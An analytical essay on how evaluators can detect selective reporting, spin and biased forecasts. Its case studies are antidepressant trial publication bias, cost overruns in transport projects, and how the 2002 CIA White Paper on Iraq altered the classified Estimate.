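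*Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* presents funnel plots for the published trials of the 12 older drugs. None shows a visible gap, although the share of unpublished trials reached 60% for sertraline and 67% for bupropion. This is probably because the published and unpublished trials were similar in size, with medians of 153 and 146 patients. Journals were missing failed trials of every size, and a funnel plot is good at revealing only the loss of small ones. Turner and colleagues note that there are many statistical tests for selective reporting, but that none can reliably detect it or rule it out.

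The one clue in the journals was that the trials succeeded too often. Even if the published effect of 0.41 were accurate, chance variation means that a trial of 153 patients, half of them on placebo, would reach statistical significance only about 72% of the time. Yet 94% of the published trials appeared to succeed. With the FDA's effect of 0.31, the same trial would succeed about 48% of the time, close to the 51% that the FDA recorded. This calculation is rough, since trials varied in size and often tested several doses. It would have justified asking the companies for the rest of their trials, but it couldn't have identified the missing ones or distinguished them from trials published with a new main result.

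An evaluator can apply the same reasoning to other advisers. If all 20 of a consultant's small case studies support the recommendation, that is more favorable results than small studies of a real but modest effect should produce.

### When silence is bad news

The reader in the ten-study example learned something from what the adviser didn't report. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models an extreme case of this, in which buyers expect any information a salesman withholds about his product to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year in *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality*.

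Suppose sellers have products of quality 1 to 5, all equally common. A seller can prove the quality of his product or say nothing, but can't lie. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, a 3, then sellers with a 4 or a 5 will speak up. The remaining products average 2, so sellers with a 3 speak up too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 also speak up. In the end only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by speaking, so buyers are right to assume that a silent seller's product is a 1.

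This argument depends on conditions that advice often fails to meet. If they were always met, selective evidence would hardly matter, because readers would see through it and advisers would give it up. The reader has to know that the adviser has the information. She also has to know which conclusion he wants, or she can't tell which results he would hide. He must be able to prove easily what he discloses, and have no other reason to withhold good news. An intelligence agency, for example, may withhold its best evidence to protect a source. And where a law requires people to disclose bad news but not good, silence is mildly reassuring.

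A registry lets the reader know what studies the adviser has. In the earlier example, a study comes out favourable with probability 0.6 if the drug works and 0.3 if it doesn't. Suppose the adviser reports a study only if it is favourable. If the reader knows that he ran one, his silence tells her that it was unfavourable, with a likelihood ratio of 0.57. If she thinks there is only an even chance that he ran one, silence has a probability of 0.70 if the drug works (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) and 0.85 if it doesn't (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7). The likelihood ratio is then 0.82, which barely changes her view, because she can't tell an adviser with an unfavourable study from one with no study.

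People may not infer bad news from silence even when they could. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experimental game in which senders with private information chose whether to disclose it to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback.

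Feedback of that kind is rare outside a laboratory. A minister who accepts a one-sided report usually isn't told afterward what it left out. A VoxEU column on the experiment advised policymakers to help customers understand silence. The simplest help for a reader of reports is a list of what the adviser could have included.

### Coding spin

Medical researchers call a distorted summary "spin". *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), by Boutron and colleagues, defines it for trials that found no significant difference on their main measure. In these trials, spin is any reporting that highlights a benefit anyway or distracts the reader from the result. The definition applies to authors "whatever their motive", so a coder can identify spin without deciding whether anyone meant to mislead or had a stake in the result.

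To code an article, a reader first needs to know the trial's main measure, preferably from the researchers' registered plan. Turner and colleagues found that few articles named one, so they treated the first comparison of drug and placebo in each article as its apparent main result and compared that with the FDA's file. If the real main result wasn't significant, the coder checks separately whether the title, the abstract and the main text suggest that the treatment worked. Typical signs are a conclusion about a subgroup of patients, a secondary measure in place of the main one, or a statement that patients improved which omits that those on placebo improved as much. Two people should do this independently and then compare, as Turner and colleagues did when extracting their data, because coders may disagree about whether a passage is spin or reasonable emphasis. By this standard, of the 14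 unsuccessful trials of the older antidepressants that were published, 11 had spin in the most prominent result.

The two desvenlafaxine trials in the joint article are a good example, though a hard one to catch. Each trial failed on its own. The article pooled them, which is legitimate and makes a real effect easier to detect. It also departed from the planned method for handling dropouts, and the pooled result became significant. Turner and colleagues' follow-up pooled the two trials using the FDA's main results and got an effect of 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28), which is compatible with no benefit. The abstract gave the significant result, while the two failures first appeared on the fifth page of the results section.

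A coder with only the article would have found those failures and could fairly have described the abstract as spin, but she couldn't have known that the analysis had changed without the FDA's file. Investigators of the 2002 intelligence on Iraq faced the same limit and had to compare summaries with the classified sources behind them.

Expertise doesn't protect readers from spin. *The ASCO Post's Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment by Boutron and colleagues on 300 clinicians who ran, wrote up or reviewed trials. Each read an abstract, with the numerical results included, from a cancer trial that had found no significant difference on its main measure. A random half received a version with spin added, and they rated the treatment as more beneficial than the other half did.

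### Without a registry

Most advisers never register anything, but an evaluator can still try to rebuild part of the record. The best time to start is when commissioning the report, before the adviser has a conclusion to defend.

The adviser should keep a dated search log, recording where they looked, what they searched for, and when and why they stopped. Motivated reasoners may honestly report everything they found and still have a biased sample, because they kept looking when the early results disappointed them and stopped when the results pleased them. The log might reveal this pattern, which a list of sources can't. It should also record which result the adviser planned to treat as the main one, so that a later change is visible.

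The evaluator should then ask for a list of all the evidence the adviser considered, with a reason for each item the report leaves out. For the reading programme, the list would include all eight schools. The list may also be selective, so the evaluator should check it against a source the adviser doesn't control. Researchers who study unpublished trials have used records from ethics boards and funding agencies, and have surveyed the trials' authors. For the reading programme, the source could be the school district, which presumably knows which schools it paid to take part.

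If no such records exist, the evaluator can do a small search of her own. Suppose she finds ten relevant studies, six favourable and four unfavourable, and the adviser's list includes all six favourable studies but only one of the unfavourable ones. If he had missed three of the ten at random, the chance that all three would be unfavourable is one in 30. He may have a good explanation, such as that the three studies tested an outdated version of the programme, but he should have to give it and apply the same criterion to the studies he kept.

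She can also ask the adviser what the strongest evidence against the conclusion is and what he makes of it. An adviser who has weighed the evidence properly can usually answer at once. One who offers something trivial either doesn't know the opposing case or doesn't want to present it, and she can often find out which by calling someone who disagrees with him.

Finally, the evaluator should ask the adviser in writing whether he knows of any relevant evidence that isn't on the list. If nobody asks, he can easily excuse an omission, even to himself. A false "no" is a lie that someone may later discover, and most people with a stake in a conclusion won't lie for it. If he refuses to answer, the evaluator has more reason than before to suspect that he is holding something back.

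These requests work less well than a registry because the adviser supplies most of the answers. He can write a log after the fact or leave an embarrassing study off the list, and if he never looked for contrary evidence, he can truthfully say that he knows of none. The FDA doesn't have to rely on a company to disclose its failed trials, because it knows about the trials before the results are in.

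## Cost forecasts by the promoters of public works

An evaluator can compare a forecast with the outcome without seeing the evidence behind the forecast. For a new city railway, that means comparing the estimated cost with the final cost. One bad estimate shows little, since any project can run into unexpected rock. But over many projects, honest errors should include both overestimates and underestimates. If the errors consistently favor the forecaster, that pattern needs an explanation.

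The agencies, companies and politicians who promote a public works project usually benefit from a low cost estimate, because a project that looks cheap is easier to approve. They often produce the estimates themselves or pay for them.

### The record of 258 projects

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. The projects were completed between 1927 and 1998 and were worth about $90 billion. They used the estimate available at the time of the decision to build, and adjusted for inflation. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects.

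| Type of project | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 |
| All | 258 | 27.6% | 38.7 |

The figures are consistent with each other, since weighting the three averages by the number of projects gives 27.6%. The paper's "9 out of 10" rounds up from 86%, which is closer to six in seven. If each project had been equally likely to come in above or below its estimate, about 129 would have overrun, give or take 8. About 222 did, which is too many for bad luck to explain.

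Flyvbjerg and his co-authors also found no sign that forecasts improved over time, whether they dated projects by the decision to build (known for 111 projects) or by completion (known for 246). But overruns varied so much that the tests could have missed a modest improvement.

The sample included every project with usable data, so it wasn't random. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the study's methods and conclusions, partly because they considered the sample unrepresentative. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the original paper had already stated this, and that the bias probably made overruns look too small, because managers of the worst projects have the most reason to withhold their accounts. They added that later datasets, the largest with 2,062 projects, had confirmed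 the results, and that a study by Love himself had found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects.

Other sources give much lower figures. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found overruns in only 34% of 542 projects in a consultancy's database. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors object that the institute removed 56 projects with very large overruns and measured overruns from a later stage. Both objections seem fair, but an evaluator should still be wary of treating 86% as a universal rate.

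### From low estimates to lying

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded in 2002 that lying best explained why cost forecasts for public works were usually too low, although they said they had not provided final proof. They argued that poor methods and inexperience would produce errors in both directions, which forecasters would gradually correct. Optimism would produce low estimates, but they thought a whole profession was unlikely to stay overoptimistic for 70 years. The incentive to underestimate, however, had persisted, and forecasters rarely suffered for being wrong.

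The argument against optimism as an explanation for forecasting errors is weak. People learn from mistakes when they get prompt, clear feedback, but a railway may open ten years after its cost was estimated. By then, the forecaster may have changed jobs, and people can blame the error on outside causes such as the weather. Flyvbjerg notes in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) that forecasters don't name optimism as a main cause of their errors, but he acknowledges that they might be unaware of their optimism.

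Classifying inaccurate forecasts as either errors or lies also leaves out motivated reasoning. The 2002 paper treats optimism "calculated on the basis of incentives" as deliberate deception, but an engineer who wants the line built may sincerely come to believe that the ground is sound.

Flyvbjerg's position has since changed. In the 2018 reply, he and his colleagues call human bias, "psychological and political", the root cause of overruns, and say that delusion and deception can both affect the same project. They rely partly on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate the time and cost of their own projects even when they know that similar ones overran. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui responded in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019) that the evidence for this explanation rests on methodological artifacts.

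The best evidence of lying comes from forecasters themselves. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on public transport forecasts. Many told him they had to "cook" their figures to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost forecast and raised the passenger forecast for a local politician who was competing for a federal grant. When the project went over budget, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Flyvbjerg and other colleagues later heard similar accounts from planners. One said that planners often know the budget is too low but also know that a high figure makes national funding less likely.

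These admissions establish that some forecasters lied, which a table of overruns could not do, but they don't establish how many. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Some of his interviewees also said they kept estimates low for a less selfish reason, so that contractors would waste less public money.

### Which estimate, and of which project?

The size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is measured from. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at contract signing, when engineers know much more about the design. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors answer that this is the right baseline for judging contractors, but that an estimate made after the decision to build couldn't have informed that decision.

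Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, measures cost increases in Swedish projects from several baselines. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was on average 4% above the estimate at the government's go-ahead decision and 11% above the estimate in the last national investment plan before that decision. But in a partly overlapping set of projects, estimates had already risen by almost 60% on average between a project's first appearance in the national plan and when it was ready to start.

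An official could therefore truthfully report an overrun of 4%, and a critic could truthfully report one of more than 60%. Eliasson argues that the early estimate matters most because the government hardly ever cancels a project once it is in the plan. He works for a university and for the Swedish Transport Administration, the agency responsible for these projects, so his argument goes against his employer's interest in looking accurate.

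Projects also change after their costs are forecast. Los Angeles added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences to its Blue Line railway at substantial cost, so a defender of the original forecast could say it was for a different railway. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors reply that promoters often leave out safety and environmental work that they will have to add later, a practice called "salami tactics". In their view, planners know from experience that projects grow, so a forecast that ignores growth is already biased.

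An evaluator can rarely tell from the records which additions planners should have foreseen and which nobody wanted until later. Eliasson reports that Swedish planning documents may list what officials added to a project, but seldom give the cost of each addition.

A forecaster may also have given the most likely cost when the reader wanted the average. Suppose that seven tunnels out of ten cost £100 million and the other three hit bad rock and cost £200 million. An honest engineer who gives the most likely cost will say £100 million, but the average is £130 million. Similarly, in Eliasson's data, most early estimates changed modestly and a minority of projects became far more expensive.

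Forecasting the most likely cost, when costs have a long upper tail, can explain a large average overrun more easily than it can explain overruns in 86% of projects. If costs follow a lognormal curve, a common model for such quantities, and forecasters predict the most likely cost, an average overrun of 28% would mean overruns in only about 66% of projects.

A best-case cost forecast is less defensible. In its 1987 share prospectus, the company behind the Channel Tunnel described 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast.

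### Honest forecasts that still come out low

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, found a more serious flaw in the argument that honest errors must cancel out. Governments compare forecasts when choosing what to build, so a project whose cost forecast happens to be too low is more likely to be chosen.

Suppose a government can afford one railway and receives three proposals, each of which would really cost £100 million. The forecasts are honest but imprecise. Each is equally likely to be £80 million, £100 million or £120 million, so they are right on average. The government builds the railway with the lowest forecast. The chance that at least one forecast is £80 million is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

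| Competing proposals | Average forecast for the winner | Over budget | On budget | Under budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 million | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | £91 million | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| 3 | £87 million | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| 5 | £83 million | 87% | 13% | under 1% |

With five proposals, the winning railway goes over budget about as often as the projects in the 2002 study did, even though no forecaster has lied or been optimistic. The forecasts that were too high were mostly for railways that nobody built, so they never enter the record. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize's value the most. Lawyers who pick the most favourable expert create a similar problem.

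My numbers exaggerate the effect by making every railway equally good. When some proposals are much better than others, planners tend to choose them despite errors in the forecasts. Eliasson and Fosgerau therefore ran a simulation with 461 real proposals for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the official figures as the true costs and benefits, added random errors, and selected the 100 proposals with the highest resulting ratio of benefits to costs. Average overruns were about 15% when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and about 30% when the standard deviation was 50%.

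Eliasson and Fosgerau assumed the size of those errors, which are large. Still, selection alone can plausibly produce overruns like those in the published studies. Selection also explains why experience might not help, because an honest forecaster whose estimates are right on average has no bias to correct. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

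The 2018 reply repeats that honest errors should be close to random, and cites the tiny probability that such lopsided errors would arise by chance. That probability rules out balanced errors, but honest forecasters could still produce lopsided ones if the projects with the most favorable forecasts were the ones that got built.

Selection also makes the 2002 data on North American roads and rail harder to interpret. American states receive most highway money through a formula, while cities compete for rail grants, so road builders have less reason to make a project look cheap. North American roads overran by 8% on average and rail by 41%. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors suggest that the weaker incentive may explain the smaller overruns on roads. But competition for money increases both the promoters' stake in a low forecast and the winner's curse, so either could explain the difference. Rail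 may also be harder to build, and the sample had only 24 North American road projects.

### What a useful track record needs

The first requirement is enough forecasts with known outcomes. Suppose the adviser on the reading programme has forecast the results of ten earlier programmes, and eight of the forecasts were too favourable. If honest errors were equally likely in either direction, eight or more of the ten would be too favourable only about 5% of the time. But if the district adopts only the programmes with the best forecasts, perhaps 70% of honest forecasts for those programmes will turn out too favourable. The chance of eight or more would then be 38%, so the adviser's record would not be unusual.

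The forecasts also have to be reasonably independent. Ten railways affected by the same rise in steel prices don't provide ten separate tests of the forecaster.

To see what honest forecasts look like, an evaluator needs forecasters without a stake. Eliasson argues that the Swedish Transport Administration comes fairly close, because its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects. Its early estimates were still much too low on average, which suggests that forecasters without a stake can also underestimate costs. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it properly, and outsiders who want the project have a strong incentive to make it look cheap.

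In a better comparison, independent engineers would estimate the cost of every proposal the promoters submit, including those the government rejects. Comparing only approved projects would be unfair to the promoters. In the example with three proposals, their winning forecasts average £87 million, while equally honest outsiders would average £100 million for the same railways. Across all the proposals, both groups should average £100 million. If the promoters' average is clearly lower than the engineers', selection can't be the reason, and the evaluator can find this out before construction starts.

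Even this comparison can't distinguish a lie from wishful thinking, and the outsiders may have a stake of their own. Eliasson mentions an Italian study in which public authorities tended to overestimate how much money their projects needed, possibly because they feared overruns.

### Correcting the forecast without judging the forecaster

A finance minister setting a budget may not need to know why estimates are low, because reference-class forecasting corrects an estimate using the outcomes of similar past projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, presents the method as a way to avoid the effects of both optimism and misrepresentation, and describes its first practical use, on large transport projects.

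*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sets out five steps for forecasting a project's cost. The planner chooses a class of comparable projects, records how they turned out, and makes an ordinary estimate for the new project. The planner then judges how reliable such estimates have been and adjusts the new one towards the class average, by more if past estimates have been less reliable.

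A planner can add a percentage, called an uplift, to the initial estimate. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives the example of a British rail project initially estimated at £4 billion. A government willing to accept a 50% chance of an overrun should add £1.6 billion, for a budget of £5.6 billion. To reduce the chance to 10%, it should add £2.7 billion, for a budget of £6.7 billion.

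The correction accounts for selection as well as bias, because the past projects also had to win approval. In the example with three proposals, adding about 15% to the winning forecast would raise the average budget to the true cost of £100 million.

Adding the same percentage uplift to every cost forecast wouldn't help the government choose a better railway because, as Eliasson and Fosgerau point out, it leaves the order of the proposals unchanged. Uplifts improve the choice only when different kinds of project need different ones. If a minister responds to overruns by demanding a higher ratio of benefits to costs, the chosen projects will be better on average but will fall further short of their forecasts, because stricter selection strengthens the winner's curse.

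Eliasson cites a 2021 study by Park which found that overruns fell after the UK introduced reference-class forecasting. That is encouraging for budgeting, but adding an uplift to estimates reduces measured overruns almost automatically, because the final cost is compared with a higher figure. The uplift could even increase spending, since Eliasson observes that project managers often treat the first estimate as a sum they are free to spend. This gives some support to the planners who told Wachs that low estimates saved money.

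Finding good data on comparable projects is the hardest part of the method, and choosing the class takes judgement. A promoter may argue that a troubled tunnel isn't comparable because its geology was unusual, or that a new line belongs with the cheapest projects in the class. Someone without a stake should therefore choose the class, preferably before seeing the promoter's estimate. Promoters who expect the ministry to add 40% to their estimate can also submit a lower one, and the ministry may not see the effect in its records until those projects are finished.

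## The case for war in Iraq, 2002: summaries compared with their sources

A summary is easier to check than a forecast of a railway's cost. An evaluator can compare the summary with its source as soon as she has both, but she has to wait until the railway is built to compare the forecast with the final cost.

In October 2002 the US Congress was about to vote on authorising force against Iraq. The American intelligence agencies had just completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A week before the vote, the CIA published an unclassified version, usually called the White Paper. The United States invaded in March 2003 and did not find the weapons. That July the White House released excerpts from the Estimate, which let outsiders see what the White Paper had changed.

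### The White Paper and the Estimate

The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the Estimate's main findings, and the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) is the White Paper. The table compares the main findings of the Estimate and the White Paper on nine subjects.

| Subject | Classified Estimate | Public White Paper |
|---|---|---|
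| Biological weapons | "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | The same without "We judge", and with possible use "against the US Homeland" added |
| Chemical production | "We assess" that Iraq has resumed making four named agents | Iraq has resumed production, "probably including" those four |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 tons, possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
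| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies think they are for enriching uranium; the Energy and State Departments disagree | "Most intelligence specialists" think so, but "some" disagree |
| Nuclear programme | Most agencies think Iraq has restarted it; State's intelligence bureau sees no "compelling case" | "Most analysts" think Iraq has restarted it |
| Drones | Probably for biological attack; the Air Force's intelligence director thinks mainly for reconnaissance | "Most analysts believe" probably for biological attack |
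| Attacks on the US | Iraq seems to be avoiding them for now, but would probably attempt them if it feared for the regime's survival | No such judgment |
| Existing nuclear weapons | "We assess" that Saddam Hussein has none yet | He "probably" has none yet |
| Genetically engineered agents | Iraq has probably developed them | Nothing |

The Senate Intelligence Committee made such a comparison in its July 2004 report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the committee concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their own judgments to the public by removing the caveats.

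To do the same for another report, an evaluator can list every claim in both documents, starting with the source so that claims missing from the summary also get a line. For each claim she then compares:

- how certain the writer is, including phrases such as "probably" and "we judge"
- what the claim rests on, and any warning that the evidence is thin
- who disagrees, and why
- how far the claim extends, including amounts, dates, places and conditions

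She should also note which way each change would push the decision-maker, and record changes in both directions. Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said the changes to the Estimate "broke all in one direction", making Iraq look more dangerous. Most did, but some omissions had the opposite effect. The White Paper leaves out the Estimate's claim about genetically engineered agents, its judgement that there was an even chance Iraq's programme included smallpox, and its report that Iraq had tried to buy software that could help it target the United States.

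Removing "we judge" from the claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons changed the message only a little, because the Estimate expressed "high confidence" in that claim. The change to the stockpile figure mattered much more. The Estimate made clear that the agencies were close to guessing, but the White Paper indicated only that the number was approximate.

It also matters that the summaries don't name those who disagreed. If eight doctors out of ten recommend surgery, a summary that "some doctors disagree" is accurate, but the patient would want to know that the two who disagree are the only surgeons. The technical experts who thought the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium worked at the Energy Department. The Air Force office that disagreed about the drones had the main responsibility for analysing such aircraft.

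When a summary leaves out the conditions on a judgment, the omission is easy to overlook. The Estimate said that Iraq would probably attempt attacks on American soil if it feared an imminent attack that threatened the regime, or possibly for revenge. The White Paper said that Iraq might use biological weapons against the United States, but not that an American invasion could provoke such an attack. That condition was probably the most important part of the judgment for a member of Congress deciding whether to authorise an invasion.

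### Testing the innocent explanations

A public version can differ from a secret one for ordinary reasons. An evaluator can ask the author to explain each change, then check whether the explanation fits the rest of the document.

Officials told the Senate committee's staff that they had removed phrases such as "we judge" "purely for stylistic reasons". They expected the White Paper to represent the whole government, so "we" no longer suited it. Seven statements introduced by "we judge" or "we assess" in the Estimate's main findings reappear in the White Paper. The editors replaced the phrase with "probably" in two of them, one about chemical fillings for missile warheads and the other saying that Saddam had no nuclear weapons yet. In the other five, they removed both the phrase and the doubt it expressed. The stylistic explanation is therefore incomplete, because the editors could remove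 "we" and still keep the doubt, but this doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead.

Mathews and Miller (2004), in *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates*, counted the same five deletions. But they cut off the White Paper's sentence on chemical production before "probably including", which made the sentence look blunter than it was. People who compare documents can also be selective, so they should quote whole sentences.

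Secrecy explains some of the omissions. Tenet wrote in *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet* that the agencies wanted to protect their sources and to avoid showing Saddam their "shortcomings" or how they expected him to act. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out the judgments about when Saddam would use his weapons. It is a weaker defence of leaving out the admissions of ignorance, because the White Paper's own discussion section states that specific information on many aspects of the programmes "is yet to be uncovered". Secrecy also cannot explain why words about the US homeland were added. When the committee asked Tenet and Stu Cohen, who had overseen the Estimate, who inserted them, an aide said they "did not know and could not explain".

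Some of the white paper's blunt sentences may be older than the Estimate's hedged ones, in which case nobody deleted a hedge from them. The National Security Council asked for the white paper in May 2002, months before Congress requested the Estimate, and Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft from July. Officials later merged the white paper with declassified parts of the Estimate. But those officials had the hedges in front of them and published the result as the agencies' view.

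After a year of investigation, the committee's staff were still trying to find out how the main differences arose. The comparison shows that the White Paper distorted the Estimate, but not who was responsible or what they wanted.

A reader in October 2002 could have found a little of this without the Estimate. The White Paper's opening summary puts the chemical stockpile at "a few hundred" tons, but its discussion section gives a range of 100 to 500 tons. The reader couldn't have found the warning about "little specific information", which appears in neither section.

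### When the source is wrong too

Even a faithful summary of the Estimate would have misled Congress. Both the Estimate and its summary state, without hedging, that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the committee's finding that the Estimate's major judgments on Iraq's weapons "either overstated, or were not supported by," the underlying intelligence.

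A full check therefore also has to compare the Estimate with the reports behind it. This requires much more access, since anyone can now compare the White Paper with the released excerpts, but the committee needed the classified reports to judge the Estimate. An evaluator who checks a summary only against the document it summarizes may certify it as accurate even though it repeats that document's mistakes.

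### One briefing, three audiences

An evaluator without the source can still learn something if the adviser has given different versions of a document to different people. The Pentagon gave different audiences different versions of a briefing on Iraq and al-Qaida.

In July 2002 Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked three staff members to re-examine intelligence reports of contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Two of the three worked in the policy office run by Douglas Feith, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. They briefed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld on 8 August and George Tenet, the CIA director, on 15 August. In September they briefed Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff.

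*OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), which the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy wrote to defend the briefing, describes how the versions differed.

| Audience | Finding on Iraqi coordination with al-Qaida over the 11 September attacks | Slide criticising the intelligence agencies' methods |
|---|---|---|
| Rumsfeld | "One indication of" coordination | Included |
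| Tenet | "One possible indication of" coordination | Left out |
| Hadley and Libby | "Some indications of possible" coordination | Included |

According to Salon (2007), the White House version had an extra slide stressing an alleged meeting in Prague between Mohamed Atta, one of the hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer.

The policy office itself said that the finding about the attacks rested on a Czech intelligence report of that meeting. All three versions listed the meeting among "known" contacts, although the CIA had said it couldn't confirm that the meeting took place. The office replied that the Czechs stood by their report and that American agencies had issued no agreed judgment that the meeting hadn't happened. That would justify calling it a "reported" contact, but not a "known" one. The White House version added the word "possible", as the office points out, but it also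 changed one indication to "some", apparently without a second report.

Continued revision is a poor explanation for the differences between versions. A change made for the second audience would usually survive in the version for the third, but the slide criticising the agencies was in the first version, missing from the second and back in the third. The office said it left the slide out because its critical tone might have distracted from the substance at a meeting that Tenet was hosting.

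That may well be true, and people do soften criticism in front of those they are criticising. But Tenet was best placed to answer the slide, and the White House officials who saw it heard no answer from him. An evaluator comparing versions should look especially for claims that the adviser showed to decision-makers but withheld from the people most able to correct them.

This check needs far less access than a full-record comparison because it requires only the different versions. The policy office sent all three to Senator Carl Levin in 2004, and he released the slides to the public three years later (Office of Senator Carl Levin, 2007).

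### May policy officials criticise intelligence?

Thomas Gimble, the Defense Department's acting Inspector General, investigated the policy office's work at the request of two senators, and his team interviewed 72 people. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008) records his February 2007 testimony that the office had produced and distributed "alternative intelligence assessments" whose conclusions partly conflicted with the consensus of the intelligence agencies. He said this was neither illegal nor unauthorised, but called it "inappropriate" because not all of the products made the disagreement clear and the office had presented some of them as intelligence.

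Fox News' *Pentagon Defends Pre-Iraq War Intelligence* reports that Feith called it "bizarre" to find the work inappropriate but authorised. The policy office argued that its staff had written a critique of intelligence, marked as a draft, and that officials who use intelligence are entitled to question it. It added that every recipient already knew the agencies' views and that nobody mistook the briefing for an official assessment. It warned that Gimble's conclusions would discourage people from challenging intelligence in future.

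Intelligence agencies can be wrong, as they were in the Estimate, and outsiders may notice an assumption that analysts have stopped questioning. Feith's staff objected that analysts assumed secular Iraqi officials and Islamist terrorists would never work together. That objection was fair, since shared enemies do sometimes bring unlikely allies together. The staff also pointed out reports that the agencies had left out of their finished work, and the agencies adopted some of the staff's suggestions.

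They also criticised analysts for underestimating how hard Iraq and al-Qaida would try to hide a relationship, but this criticism was weaker. If the two could hide it perfectly, a search would find nothing whether or not they were allies, so finding nothing would not be evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). If they could hide it only partly, finding nothing would count somewhat against an alliance. It would not count in favour of one in either case.

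It is harder to judge whether the briefing was only a critique. One slide included the words "Intelligence indicates cooperation in all categories; mature, symbiotic relationship". The slide's title was a question about what each side "would" want from a relationship, and the office replied that the content was therefore hypothetical. But the quoted line states what intelligence indicates, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency both rejected it. Gimble answered "Partially" when asked whether the underlying intelligence supported the office's analysis.

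In Fox News' *Former Defense Undersecretary Douglas Feith on FNS*, Feith said that nobody in his office had ever claimed an "operational relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaida. No slide in the briefing stated one as fact, but the briefing raised to every audience the possibility that the two had coordinated over the attacks of 11 September, which would have been an operational relationship.

Gimble's draft report recommended that the office state the agencies' consensus whenever it disagreed, and explain why. The office objected that this would force it to check every policy paper with the agencies. That might be a real burden for routine papers, but staff writing a briefing specifically to dispute the agencies' view must already have known that view, and could have described it in a sentence with little effort.

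### Accurate reports can add up to a misleading file

Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, criticized the administration's questions as well as its statements. The Sun Journal quotes his complaint about the administration's "voracious appetite" for material linking Saddam to al-Qaida. He observed that with enough effort, investigators can link almost anyone in international terrorism to almost anyone else.

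Repeated questions can distort a body of reporting even if every report is accurate and nobody withholds anything. Suppose the raw files contain 100 relevant documents, of which 30 suggest cooperation between Iraq and al-Qaida and 70 suggest distrust. One search for either kind finds 20% of the documents of that kind, and analysts write an accurate report on each. After one search for each kind, there are 6 reports of cooperation and 14 of distrust, the same proportions as in the raw files.

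Now suppose officials ask for nine more searches for cooperation and none for distrust. Each search has a 0.8 chance of missing any given document, so the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The ten searches will therefore find about 27 of the 30 documents that suggest cooperation.

| | Suggest cooperation | Suggest distrust | Share suggesting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw files | 30 | 70 | 30% |
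| Reports after one search for each | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| Reports after ten searches for cooperation and one for distrust | 27 | 14 | 66% |

Someone checking each report against its source would find no mistakes. A new reader would still conclude that most of the intelligence suggested cooperation.

An evaluator can detect this if the agencies' search log also records who asked for each search. In the example, she could correct for it too. Ten searches find 89% of the documents on cooperation and one search finds 20% of those on distrust, so dividing 27 by 0.89 and 14 by 0.20 gives back 30 and 70. With real searches she wouldn't know the success rates, but ten logged requests to look for links and one to look for evidence against them would be enough reason to order more searches for evidence against them.

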